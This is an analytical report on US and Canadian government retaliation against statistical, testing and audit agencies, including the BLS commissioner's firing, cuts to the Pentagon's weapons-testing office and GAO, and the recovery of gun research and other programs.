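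A year later, tax records provided some evidence against the accusation that the bureau had understated job growth to embarrass Trump. If it had, the records should have shown more jobs in March 2026 than the bureau's survey did. They showed 79,000 fewer, or 0.1% of the total, according to *Nos EUA, revisão preliminar do payroll aponta ajuste de -79 mil vagas* (2026). This benchmark revision was smaller than the average of 0.2%, up or down, over the previous ten years. The figure is preliminary until February 2027, and overestimates in other months could have hidden an underestimate in May and June.

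### The administration's better argument

The White House had a stronger case that the bureau's data had become less reliable. It complained in *BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence* (2025) that the bureau kept publishing overly optimistic figures and then revising them down, and that the faulty May and June reports had let the Federal Reserve keep interest rates too high. On September 9, the bureau announced a preliminary benchmark revision that lowered its estimate of job growth for the year to March 2025 by 911,000. The White House's *BLS Revisions Show President Trump Was Right* (2025) called it the largest on record.

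There were real problems behind these complaints. Only 43% of the employers selected for the survey took part and supplied data in 2024, down from about 58% before 2020. The share of participants replying in time for the first estimate had also fallen, from around 70% before the pandemic to 60%. Horrigan accepts that this makes the first estimates more erratic, and that June's revision was the largest since 2003, excluding the pandemic months. The errors also tend to be overestimates. NDTV Profit's *US Job Growth Marked Down 79,000 In Preliminary Estimate* reported that preliminary benchmarks had lowered the job count in seven of the past eight years. Such frequent overestimates point to a problem the agency needs to fix, possibly in the model it uses for businesses too new to survey.

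The overestimates occurred under presidents of both parties. They are also hard to explain as a plot against Trump, because the high initial figures for May and June made the economy under him look better for weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service, falling response rates did not cause the monthly revisions, although they may have made the benchmark revisions larger.

Replacing the commissioner would not get more employers to reply on time. The obvious remedies are to spend more on getting replies or to wait longer before publishing. Treasury & Risk's *Question of speed vs accuracy of US jobs data rekindled* (2025) reports that Republican senators had raised the second possibility after the large revision of 2024, asking whether the bureau had to publish on the first Friday of the month. Waiting would make the data less useful for quick decisions. In her first public remarks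 after the firing, McEntarfer compared real-time economic data to live traffic updates, which help people make such decisions, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Former Commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics Erika McEntarfer ’95 Spoke*.

### The motive

Trump fired the commissioner within hours of a specific finding and connected the two himself. Comparison with earlier commissioners also suggests that the finding prompted the firing. Econbrowser's *What other BLS commissioners should've been fired but weren't* (2025) lists six who kept their jobs after two-month revisions of comparable size relative to total employment. One was William Beach, whom Trump had appointed and did not fire after the bureau lowered its estimate for March 2020 by 672,000 jobs.

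Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the 2025 revisions were the largest since 1968. Horrigan replies that June's was only the 14th-largest downward revision since 1979. But his ranking covers single months, so it does not show how unusual the two-month total was.

Trump might have wanted to replace a Biden appointee anyway, but he had left McEntarfer in place for more than six months. He may also have believed that she had manipulated the data, but then he could have ordered an inquiry, and he would still have fired her because of what the bureau published. The evidence of retaliation is stronger here than in any of the earlier cases, including the 1996 cut to gun research.

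### A year without a confirmed commissioner

William Wiatrowski, the longtime deputy commissioner, took over as acting head. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, the chief economist at the Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau. Both conservative and liberal economists objected, and in September the White House confirmed that it had withdrawn the nomination. In January 2026 Trump chose Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined the bureau in 2015. Beach told Gurley and Ackerman, in *Trump taps career staffer to lead statistics agency whose chief he fired*, that he was "relieved".

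The Senate confirmed Matsumoto on August 7, 2026, by 51 votes to 47, in a vote that also covered dozens of other nominees. Hours earlier, the bureau had again lowered its figures for May and June. These were the largest such revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing, according to Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*. Wiatrowski, who had been in charge when staff compiled the revised figures, stayed on as deputy.

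There is no sign that the bureau began softening its results. In the year after the firing, it reported job losses in some months and a jump in inflation. Its revisions have gone both up and down. ANI's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the bureau revised job growth for August and September upward by 84,000.

The bureau publishes less than it used to, mainly because it lacks money and staff. In 2025 it reduced the sample for its consumer price index and stopped producing about 350 producer price indexes. Because of the 43-day government shutdown that autumn, it published no unemployment rate for October, the first such gap in its history. More than a third of its senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026. Retaliation for the jobs report can't explain all of this. Mutikani notes that funding had been inadequate under both parties,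 and The Dispatch's *Trump's Love-Hate Relationship With Labor Statistics* (2025) reports that the administration had proposed cutting the bureau's budget before Trump attacked it.

The effect on trust is harder to judge. Private economists worried about the data after the firing and welcomed Matsumoto's nomination, but their comments are a poor measure of public opinion. The San Francisco Fed's *Update on Payroll Employment Gains Data Revisions* notes that doubts about the data were already circulating before August 2025, so any loss of confidence has more than one possible cause.

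### Removal as a substitute for a cut

Unlike an enacted budget cut, McEntarfer's removal needed no vote in Congress. It took effect the same day, although she was in the second year of a four-year term. Congress could not reinstate a commissioner through a spending bill, the way it could restore the Chemical Safety Board's money.

Because Trump gave his reason for the firing in public, the heads of other agencies could see that one unwelcome report might get them fired too. A budget cut, by contrast, can look like ordinary austerity. In April 2026 the administration also removed the director of the government's AI testing center.

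Removing the commissioner, however, is a weak way to change the numbers. The career staff who calculated the July 2025 figures also calculated the August ones. The president also could not choose a permanent successor alone, as Antoni's withdrawal showed. The figures are at greater risk if the pressure reaches the staff who calculate them.

### Argentina after 2007

Guillermo Moreno, Argentina's commerce secretary, pressed staff at the national statistics institute, INDEC, to reveal which shops they visited to collect prices, which the law kept confidential. In early 2007 the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the consumer price index, and gave control of it to more compliant officials. Official inflation soon fell well below what shoppers and private economists observed.

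The economist Alberto Cavallo later checked the index against prices from a large supermarket's website. Between October 2007 and March 2011, the online prices implied an inflation rate nearly three times the official one. The same method roughly matched the official figures in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, so the method probably did not cause the gap.

An error of that size soon affects people's incomes. If prices rise by 24% a year and the official rate is 8%, a pension that follows the official rate loses about a third of its purchasing power in three years. The government saved money because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with official inflation.

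In 2011 Argentina's government fined private economists who published higher estimates. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund formally censured the country over its data, the first such censure of any member. A new government suspended the index after taking office in December 2015 and began publishing a rebuilt one the next year.

A similar deception would be harder to sustain in the US jobs figures, which can be checked against employers' tax records, but those records don't cover prices. The bureau's career staff may also lose some job protections. The Trump administration plans to reclassify about 50,000 federal employees whose work it considers relevant to policy, which unions say would make them easier to fire. Erica Groshen, who led the bureau from 2013 to 2017, told Mutikani that she fears the administration will include statisticians.

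## 2025 to 2026: Cuts aimed at the Pentagon's weapons testers and Congress's auditors

Erika McEntarfer lost her job over figures her bureau had published. The Pentagon's weapons testers lost most of their civilian posts in May 2025, apparently over a missile shield project called Golden Dome, before they had any results to report on it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, later assessed the damage to the testing office. By then, House Republicans had twice proposed deep cuts to GAO as well.

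### What the testing office can do

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create it, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The military services test their own new weapons but also want them approved, which gives them a reason to choose easy conditions. The office therefore reviews their test plans and results and reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress.

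The law requires the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to oversee every large program. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) gives the thresholds as $525 million for research and development, in 2020 dollars, or $3 billion for procurement. The office cannot stop a program, however badly the weapon performs, so its influence depends on whether generals and legislators believe it. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that Congress did believe it.

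The testing office had opponents long before Golden Dome, because a bad report can interrupt a weapon's funding. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* describes a failed attempt to abolish the office through the defense bill for fiscal 1996. A draft clause in the fiscal 2015 bill would have required it not to delay programs or raise their costs unnecessarily.

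### From the Golden Dome memo to the cut

In *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, Bertrand reports the sequence of events that several officials described to CNN. At the end of April 2025, the Pentagon's weapons testing office circulated a memo that put Golden Dome on its oversight list. The office had little choice, because the administration expected the project to cost $175 billion over three years. Days later, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, asked for a meeting. Musk's company SpaceX was competing for a role in Golden Dome. The DOGE representatives asked about the office's plans for the year and seemed surprised that the law required much of its work. On May 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo cutting the office, and the staff learned of it the next day.

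The memo cut the office's authorized civilian positions by 76%, from 126 to 30, and ended its contractor support. The loss of actual staff was smaller. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that GAO found 106 of the 126 positions were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff at 94, including 12 from the military. Albon also put it at 94 and reported that 46 would remain, so by that count the office lost about half its people.

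One defense official told Bertrand that the administration was worried about problems independent testers might find in Golden Dome. "This administration only wants wins," the official said. Albon's sources, also anonymous, said the Golden Dome listing was the final provocation after years of tension between the office and the services. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the decision "appears retaliatory" and blamed Hegseth's opposition to some of the office's recent oversight decisions.

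Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the cut had "nothing to do with Golden Dome and everything to do with rooting out redundancies". Hegseth's memo cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is over $3 million for each of the 96 abolished positions, so most of the saving must have come from contractors and other spending, not salaries. The saving is also only about half a percent of what the administration planned to spend on Golden Dome each year, and independent testers could recover that much by finding one serious design fault early.

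### What the office lost

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee weapons tests. The number of programs on its oversight list fell 35%, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after ranging between 237 and 266 in the previous four years. Part of the drop had causes other than staff cuts. According to Military Times (2026), some programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight.

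Staffing has partly recovered, as GAO's figures for authorized civilian positions show:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

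The first column adds up to 89 instead of 126, perhaps because GAO left out a unit that the reorganization abolished. Based on 126 positions, the office went from about two programs per position before the cut to nearly four in January 2026, even though its list of programs was much shorter by then. If the true starting figure was 89, the ratio rose from three to nearly four.

The remaining staff also know less about some of the weapons they oversee. Officers told GAO that they now had programs outside their expertise and that the office lacked electronic warfare specialists. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor, managed the Pentagon's raw test data, and officers lost access for about two months when the institute's contract stopped. The office also lost its deputy directors, senior executives who had roughly the standing of a two-star general in dealings with the services.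 Because the office can only persuade, losing that standing may matter as much as losing the positions. Lower-ranking officers now do the deputies' jobs in addition to their own.

The order to drop work not required by law is particularly risky for weapons on the Pentagon's fast track, known as the middle tier of acquisition, because these programs fall outside the office's formal mandate. Congress provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand oversight of them, but by February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on the office's oversight list. Officers worried that the services could put weapons on the fast track to avoid testing.

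Much of GAO's evidence comes from these officers, who have an interest in a larger office. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it did not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault the office had missed. But fewer people are now looking for such faults, which might take years to appear.

Congress has tried to reverse the cut without setting a staffing level. The defense policy act for fiscal 2026 required the defense secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The administration then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft. In the statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, appropriators also gave the office 60 days to report on the effects of the reorganization. By May, the office had missed that deadline.

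### The missing test reports

On July 30, 2026, the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. The restriction became widely known in August. The Pentagon said adversaries could use artificial intelligence to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). At her 2025 nomination hearing, Henninger had promised Senator Elizabeth Warren that the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

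The security argument has some basis, because AI does make it easier to combine facts from thousands of pages. But it supports careful editing of future reports better than it supports hiding old ones that anyone could have copied years ago. POGO, a nonprofit that monitors the government, found that the Pentagon office had removed only the links to the reports. On August 17 the files were still on the same website, where a search engine could find them, so the change hindered ordinary readers more than it would a foreign intelligence service.

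Withholding the reports also appears to break the law. The office must give Congress a version of its annual report that can be distributed without restriction, and the Pentagon must post on a public website any report that the law requires it to send Congress. The Pentagon briefly hid the reports once before, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but still gave printed copies to news organizations. Under President Biden, officials tried to restrict the reports but gave up after public criticism. Efforts to hide them therefore predate the dispute over Golden Dome. In 2026, however, the Pentagon also blocked publication of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 fighter, and the government's AI testing center has halted its public reports.

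### Retaliation before the result

Punishment for an expected result is harder to prove than punishment for a published one, because officials have no finding to complain about. Critics of the plans to close the Experimental Lakes Area and the Chemical Safety Board suspected that officials wanted to head off unwelcome results, but could not identify a planned study that worried anyone. Critics of the testing office cut can cite the Golden Dome memo, which came about four weeks before it.

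Officials had reason to expect bad results. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that opposes Golden Dome, told Military Times that the administration knew the shield's space-based interceptors would not do well in real tests. Murphy could not know what the administration believed, but a shield of more than 100 programs is unlikely to pass every test the first time.

An official who expects a system to fail its tests also has a reason to cut the testers' staff before they publish. Cutting staff afterward looks like revenge and leaves the failure on the record, whereas after an early cut critics can only guess what the testers would have found. But a weaker office can't endorse the system convincingly if it works, so cutting early makes most sense for an official who thinks the system will probably fail, or who cares more about the schedule than about its performance.

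Hegseth did care about speed. He said the restructuring would let the services "go faster", and in November 2025 he made speed the organizing principle of Pentagon purchasing. The Pentagon also later told Warren that DOGE, which was seeking cuts across the government, had taken part in the review. The office would therefore probably have lost some staff even without Golden Dome. But it lost 76% of its positions, while the federal workforce shrank by 12%, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the reorganization. If the internal review had found duplication, the department could have shown Congress the evidence.

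The pattern of restored positions counts against the Golden Dome explanation. By January 2026, the space and strategic unit, which presumably covers missile defense, had got back six of its 11 lost positions, while the land warfare unit had got back one of 15. Someone determined to protect Golden Dome from testers would be unlikely to have rebuilt the space and strategic unit so quickly, although the office's own managers may have chosen which positions to restore.

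There is moderate evidence that the listing of Golden Dome prompted the cut, and weaker evidence that it explains the cut's size. The cut came soon after a specific event, but the accounts of the motive come from anonymous officials, and CNN and Defense News may have spoken to some of the same people. The evidence is stronger than in the Chemical Safety Board case and much weaker than in McEntarfer's, where Trump gave the reason himself.

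### The auditors and the withheld money

GAO, Congress's auditor, also decides whether presidents have illegally withheld money. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel spending can withhold the money for 45 days while asking Congress to approve the cut. If Congress does not approve it in that time, the president must release the money. The act also lets the comptroller general, who heads GAO, sue for the money's release.

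By June 2025, GAO had found that Trump had illegally blocked appropriated funds, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). Later that summer, he used what budget experts call a pocket rescission. A president who asks Congress to cancel funding with less than 45 days left in the fiscal year can withhold the money until it expires, even if Congress never agrees. Trump cancelled $4.9 billion in foreign aid this way, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him. On September 25, 2026, with five days left in the fiscal year, he tried to cancel more than $800 million of mostly domestic spending the same way. Four days later, GAO ruled that this was illegal "regardless of size", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*.

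The White House budget office argues that GAO has no authority over the administration because it belongs to the legislative branch. This serious constitutional argument gives the executive a reason to ignore GAO's opinions or challenge them in court, but it does not explain why Congress would want to weaken an auditor that defends congressional control of spending.

### Two proposed cuts

On June 22, 2025, House Republicans published a bill that would have given GAO $415.4 million for fiscal 2026, $396.5 million (49%) less than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). Democrats called the cut political retribution. Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee said they wanted to curtail the agency's "self-directed, liberal initiatives", as MeriTalk reported.

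The Senate committee voted in July to keep GAO's budget at $811.9 million, and the law that Trump signed on November 12, 2025, kept it there. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reports that almost 200 employees still left after the budget fight, more than 120 of them through early retirement or buyouts. Some would have retired anyway, and rising costs would have reduced what the same budget could pay for. But like the Chemical Safety Board's staff, GAO's employees had just watched one chamber of Congress try to cut much of their agency's budget.

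House Republicans tried again in 2026 with a fiscal 2027 bill that gave GAO $611.9 million, a 25% cut that Democrats on the committee expected to eliminate over 1,000 jobs. The bill also barred the comptroller general from suing over withheld money unless both chambers passed a resolution allowing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026), the committee voted 33 to 27 against an amendment to give GAO more money and 34 to 28 against one to remove the restriction on lawsuits. It then approved the bill on May 20.

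Saving money does not explain either proposal. The 2026 bill proposed cutting GAO by $396.5 million but was only $51 million smaller overall than the year before, so the rest of it must have grown by about $345 million. The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) lists an overall increase of $42.5 million. In a section on efficiency, the committee promised to streamline Congress's "research and support agencies", but it proposed more money for the Congressional Budget Office, the Library of Congress and the Congressional Research Service, and $200 million less for GAO.

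The ban on lawsuits is better evidence of motive than the timing, since GAO publishes so often that any cut would come soon after some report. A committee that only thought GAO was too large or too liberal could have cut its budget without protecting the administration from being sued. Republicans may sincerely think that GAO is biased, and no committee member seems to have said that a particular ruling caused the cut. Even so, there is fairly strong evidence that GAO's findings on withheld money provoked the proposals, and it is stronger than the evidence in the Golden Dome case.

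GAO does not seem to have softened its work in response. It published its critical report on the testing office six weeks after the committee's vote, and its ruling against Trump's second pocket rescission three months after that.

The proposed cut for 2027 is unlikely to become law. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans released a draft in November 2026 with $860 million for GAO, the amount the agency had requested, and no ban on lawsuits. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (Akin, 2026), a law firm's note, reports that the White House was preparing to extend the current stopgap from December 11 to March 31, which would leave the final decision to the Democratic majorities that take over Congress in January. The White House's request for the extension also included $5 billion for Golden Dome.

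Gene Dodaro, GAO's longtime head, retired in December 2025, and an acting comptroller general has run the agency since. Heller reports that Republicans are trying to get a permanent successor confirmed before they lose control of Congress. That person will decide whether GAO sues over withheld money, so the appointment could matter more than the budget.

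## 1999 to 2026: Which programs recovered, and how far

The Pentagon's testing office grew back from 30 authorized civilian positions to 45 within about seven months of its cut. Outcomes vary widely among the older cases, where the bodies have had much longer to recover. Canada's lake research station lost about a year, funding for American gun research returned after 23 years, and the Office of Technology Assessment never reopened.

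A program can regain its budget but not its staff, or regain its staff but not permission to do its earlier work, so the table compares the recoveries on four measures.

| Program | Time until money or permission returned | Capacity regained | People | The restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun research at the CDC and NIH | 23 years (1996 to 2019) | More than the old budget, until layoffs in 2025 | Mostly newcomers | Reinterpreted, still in force |
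| Experimental Lakes Area | About a year (2013 to 2014) | Most of it | Some moved to the new operator | The federal department no longer runs the site |
| Canada's compulsory long-form census | Ten years between censuses (2006 to 2016) | All of it | Most staff stayed, but the chief had resigned | Reversed |
| Canadian scientists' freedom to speak | Eight years (2007 to 2015) | Part of it | Most had stayed | Replaced with new rules |
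| Health research agency | Three years (1996 to 1999) | The budget, but not the guidelines | The agency stayed open throughout | None in law |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Never | Part of it, inside GAO | Dispersed | Congress kept the founding law but provides no money |

### Restarting gun research

President Obama's attempt to restart gun research in January 2013 relied on a new reading of the law. The White House reviewed the spending clauses and concluded that the research he had ordered "is not prohibited by any appropriations language", Scientific American reported. But the CDC had apparently never thought it was prohibited. The Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019) cites a 2017 GAO report in which CDC officials said they had read the 1996 clause as a ban on advocacy only. They had limited the research because Congress had taken away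 its funding and because they had learned that further cuts were possible if it continued, a threat that a White House legal opinion could not remove.

In 2015, the House Republicans' committee report said the clause was meant to keep any money "from being spent on gun research", including data collection that might later support limits on guns. Two years later, the committee went back to describing it as a ban on advocacy, according to *Spending bill’s gun research line* (Greenberg, 2018). The clause itself still banned only advocacy, but a cautious official had to consider the committee's interpretation as well as the law.

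In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. The next month, Congress added a sentence to the statement accompanying its spending law, noting that the health secretary had said the CDC "has the authority to conduct research on the causes of gun violence". Stephanie Murphy, a Florida Democrat who had worked to get the sentence included, said it "effectively repeals" the Dickey Amendment. Researchers told Greenberg that she had overstated its effect. Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University said the sentence changed nothing because it came with no money. David Hemenway of Harvard predicted that there would still be very little funding a year later.

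Hemenway was right about the year, but in December 2019 Congress provided $25 million for fiscal 2020, half for the CDC and half for NIH. The Parkland shooting helps explain the change but cannot fully explain it, because the Newtown shooting had killed more people and produced no such funding. Democrats had also taken control of the House in January 2019. Their bill would have given the CDC alone $25 million, so the final law was a compromise with a Republican Senate.

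The compromise left the clause in place, and Congress has kept renewing it. Rosenberg, who ran the injury center in 1996, told Greenberg that it was "very important not to undo" the amendment, because it gave nervous legislators political cover to support the research. He may be right, but a future committee could still read the clause as a ban.

### What the new money paid for

The CDC's $12.5 million was nearly five times the $2.6 million it lost in 1996, or about three times after inflation. The Trace (2024) counted at least $137.1 million in federal grants for 127 projects since 2020, compared with $24.5 million in the previous five years. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* gives a higher figure of over $150 million from the CDC and NIH between 2020 and 2022 alone. Congress had set aside $75 million for those three years, so that total must include grants from the agencies' general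 budgets.

NSSF (2019), the gun industry's trade association, denies there was ever a freeze. It lists CDC studies of guns and suicide, and of noise and lead at shooting ranges. These studies support the CDC's claim that it never read the clause as a complete ban. But The Trace puts average federal spending from 2005 to 2015 at under $500,000 a year, and even Stark and Shah's broader count comes to less than $2 million a year, too little to pay for many large studies.

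Publications had already begun to recover before Congress provided dedicated money. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, counted articles on preventing gun injuries that acknowledged support from federal health agencies:

| Period | Articles | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 to 1996 | 38 | 3 |
| 1997 to 2013 | 145 | 9 |
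| 2014 to 2019 | 154 | 26 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 189 | 63 |

The average roughly tripled in the six years after Obama's directive, while the CDC was still holding back. NIH probably accounts for much of the increase, since it had never withdrawn from the subject to the same extent. Many of the articles from 2020 to 2022 must have come from older grants. The earliest counts may be too low if authors named their funders less carefully then. Even so, the figures suggest that the 2013 attempt failed mainly at the CDC, and that research elsewhere was recovering before the $25 million arrived.

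### Gun research since 2025

The second Trump administration cut staff at the CDC's injury center, as it was doing at EPA's laboratories, without waiting for Congress to cut the budget. On April 1, 2025, it laid off most of the center's Division of Violence Prevention, according to Michigan Public (2025). The University of Michigan, summarizing a report in The Trace, puts the loss at about three-quarters of the division. Dozens of people who ran WISQARS, the CDC's public database of injuries and deaths, also lost their jobs.

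The layoffs were part of a plan to remove 10,000 people from the health department, and they also hit the teams working to prevent sexual violence. Gun research may therefore not have been the target, though NRA-ILA's *No Fooling* (2025) presented the layoffs as a cut to an "anti-gun" center. Roll Call's *Health groups urge RFK Jr. to reinstate injury center staff* (2025) reported that more than 40 health and safety groups asked Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, to bring the staff back.

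The president's fiscal 2026 request would have abolished the injury center on the grounds that states could do its work better, according to CT Mirror (2026). Congress refused, and COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) shows that the center kept its $761.4 million and that the CDC and NIH each kept $12.5 million for gun research. The $12.5 million is the same as in fiscal 2020, so it buys less after inflation, and the CDC now has far fewer people to oversee the work.

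The House committee had tried to end the gun research money in that bill, and it tried again in June 2026. Its report complained of the CDC's "historic avoidance of research into the crimes and fatalities prevented through self-defense", according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Studies of how often guns prevent crimes would be reasonable to fund, but the committee proposed no money for gun research of any kind. Its complaint resembles the one members made in 1996 and is fairly good evidence that the direction of the research still provokes the cuts. The two chambers had not settled the bill by the fall, so the money continued under the stopgap law, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

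### Canada's faster recoveries

The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a nonprofit research organization in Winnipeg, took over the Experimental Lakes Area in April 2014. Ontario promised up to C$2 million a year, about what the site had cost the federal government to run, and the institute also drew on a smaller federal contribution, research grants and donations. Some of the station's scientists moved to the institute. The long-term lake measurements continued, although the 2013 season was disrupted and a planned nano-silver experiment started late.

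In 2018 researchers at the site spilled diluted bitumen, the form in which oil sands crude moves through pipelines, into enclosures in one of the lakes. Critics had accused Harper's ministers of wanting to prevent research on the effects of oil production. The experiment would have been very hard to do anywhere else in Canada if the site had closed for good, though this does not prove the critics were right about the motive.

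Justin Trudeau's Liberals won the October 2015 election and restored Canada's compulsory long-form census the day after they took office, in time for the 2016 count. Nearly 98% of the households that received it replied, compared with 69% for the voluntary survey in 2011. A 2017 law gave the chief statistician more control over methods and required ministers to publish any instructions overruling the chief statistician's decisions. The cabinet can still change the census questions, but a dispute like the one that led Sheikh to resign would be harder to hide.

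The new government also told federal scientists in November 2015 that they could speak to reporters, and their union later won a similar promise in its contract. When the union repeated its survey in 2017, 53% of respondents said they could not speak freely to the media, down from 90% in 2013. Much of the fall is likely to be real, because both surveys probably had a similar bias. But in 2017 many scientists still either did not trust the change or worked for managers who had not adopted it.

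### The health research agency's second crisis

By fiscal 1999, the health research agency had regained its old budget, before adjusting for inflation, when Congress gave it about $171 million. In December 1999, Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), dropping "policy" from the name. The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, had estimated in a report that fall that medical errors killed at least 44,000 people a year in American hospitals. Congress soon gave the agency money to study patient safety, a less divisive subject than its earlier work.

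The agency did not resume writing clinical guidelines. It paid for reviews of the evidence, supported an independent panel that issues advice on preventive care, and ran an online collection of other organizations' guidelines until 2018. It estimated that practices introduced because of its research on hospital infections prevented 20,500 deaths from 2014 to 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (2026). Its budget rose from $163 million in 1995 to $369 million in fiscal 2025, but prices roughly doubled over those 30 years, so the increase was less than a tenth in real terms.

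Most of AHRQ's grant program then stopped. The agency's staff fell from about 300 in early 2025 to 74 by July 2026. That month it told researchers that it was halting at least 104 grants. AcademyHealth's *AHRQ Stopped Funding 150 Research Awards* (2026) later gave a higher number. Congress had provided $345 million for the year, but KFF Health News found that the agency had spent less than $15 million on grants. Health officials say they only declined to continue the grants and did not terminate them.

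GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services—Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*, a decision of October 7, 2026, concerned grant money withheld the year before. GAO concluded that the health department had broken the law by not spending $78 million, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*. The House committee has proposed abolishing the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality for fiscal 2027, as it had several times before, arguing that other agencies do similar work.

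There is little sign that a finding provoked these cuts. AHRQ's director, Roger Klein, has accused earlier administrations of replacing scientific neutrality with "moral signaling" about diversity. But KFF Health News examined about 20 of the cancelled grants and found that nearly all overlapped with priorities Klein had listed. The Spokesman-Review's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* describes one of them, a 40-hospital trial of ways to use antibiotics more carefully. Antibiotic resistance was on Klein's list. In the 1990s the agency had protected itself by giving up its most controversial work. That protected it for nearly 30 years, but not from an administration that was also cutting uncontroversial research.

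### A substitute for the technology office

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it in a spending bill. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to do that, but the full House never voted on the money, and the final spending law left it out.

GAO began producing technology assessments as an experiment in 2002. In January 2019 it set up a permanent Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which started with about 50 people and later grew to more than 100, about half the size of the old Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The team does some of the same work, explaining technologies to Congress and describing policy options. But it has no governing board of legislators from both parties, which OTA used to agree on topics and defend its reports.

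The team also depends on GAO's budget. House Republicans have twice proposed deep cuts to GAO, apparently because of its rulings on withheld money, and such a cut could easily leave Congress without the team's technology advice as well.

### What helped programs recover

A change of government helped most when the cabinet alone had made the original decision. Trudeau's ministers could reverse Harper's census decision in a day, whereas gun research needed both chambers of Congress and the president to approve new funding. Its supporters have to win that approval again every year.

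Shocking events led to recovery less reliably. A breakthrough followed the Parkland shooting but not the Newtown shooting, probably because of who controlled the House. Such events seem to help only when people who already want to restore the program have enough votes to do it.

Outside organizations shortened the interruption by taking over or funding the work. The lakes had a new operator within about a year. Private foundations kept some gun researchers working, and Cassandra Crifasi of Johns Hopkins told The Trace that foundations still paid for most of her research in 2024. She added that federal grants allow longer studies that foundations are less likely to support.

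Keeping experienced staff may matter more than any of these factors. Statistics Canada still employed people who knew how to run a compulsory census, so it needed only permission to run one again. With only six cases, several from the same country and the same election, the pattern could partly be a coincidence. But it fits gun research, where funding returned long before there were enough experienced researchers to use it.

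### What money did not restore

Garen Wintemute's research group at the University of California, Davis, shrank from about 12 people to four after the 1996 clause. In 2021 he said it would take another five to ten years to have enough experienced gun researchers (Corujo and DiMartino, *Decadeslong gap in gun violence research funding has lasting impact*, 2021). Hemenway said that for 25 years he had never advised a doctoral student to enter the field, because "they couldn't make a living" (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health).

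Wiebe (2024), in *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, tried to trace this missing generation through article authorship. He counted researchers as founders if their first gun article had no experienced gun researcher as senior author. He then looked for people whose first gun article had a founder as senior author, and for the people they trained in turn. There were 14 founders by 1990, 31 by 2000, 48 by 2010 and 79 by 2020. The field gained 17 founders in the 1990s and another 17 in the 2000s, so people do not seem to have stopped entering it.

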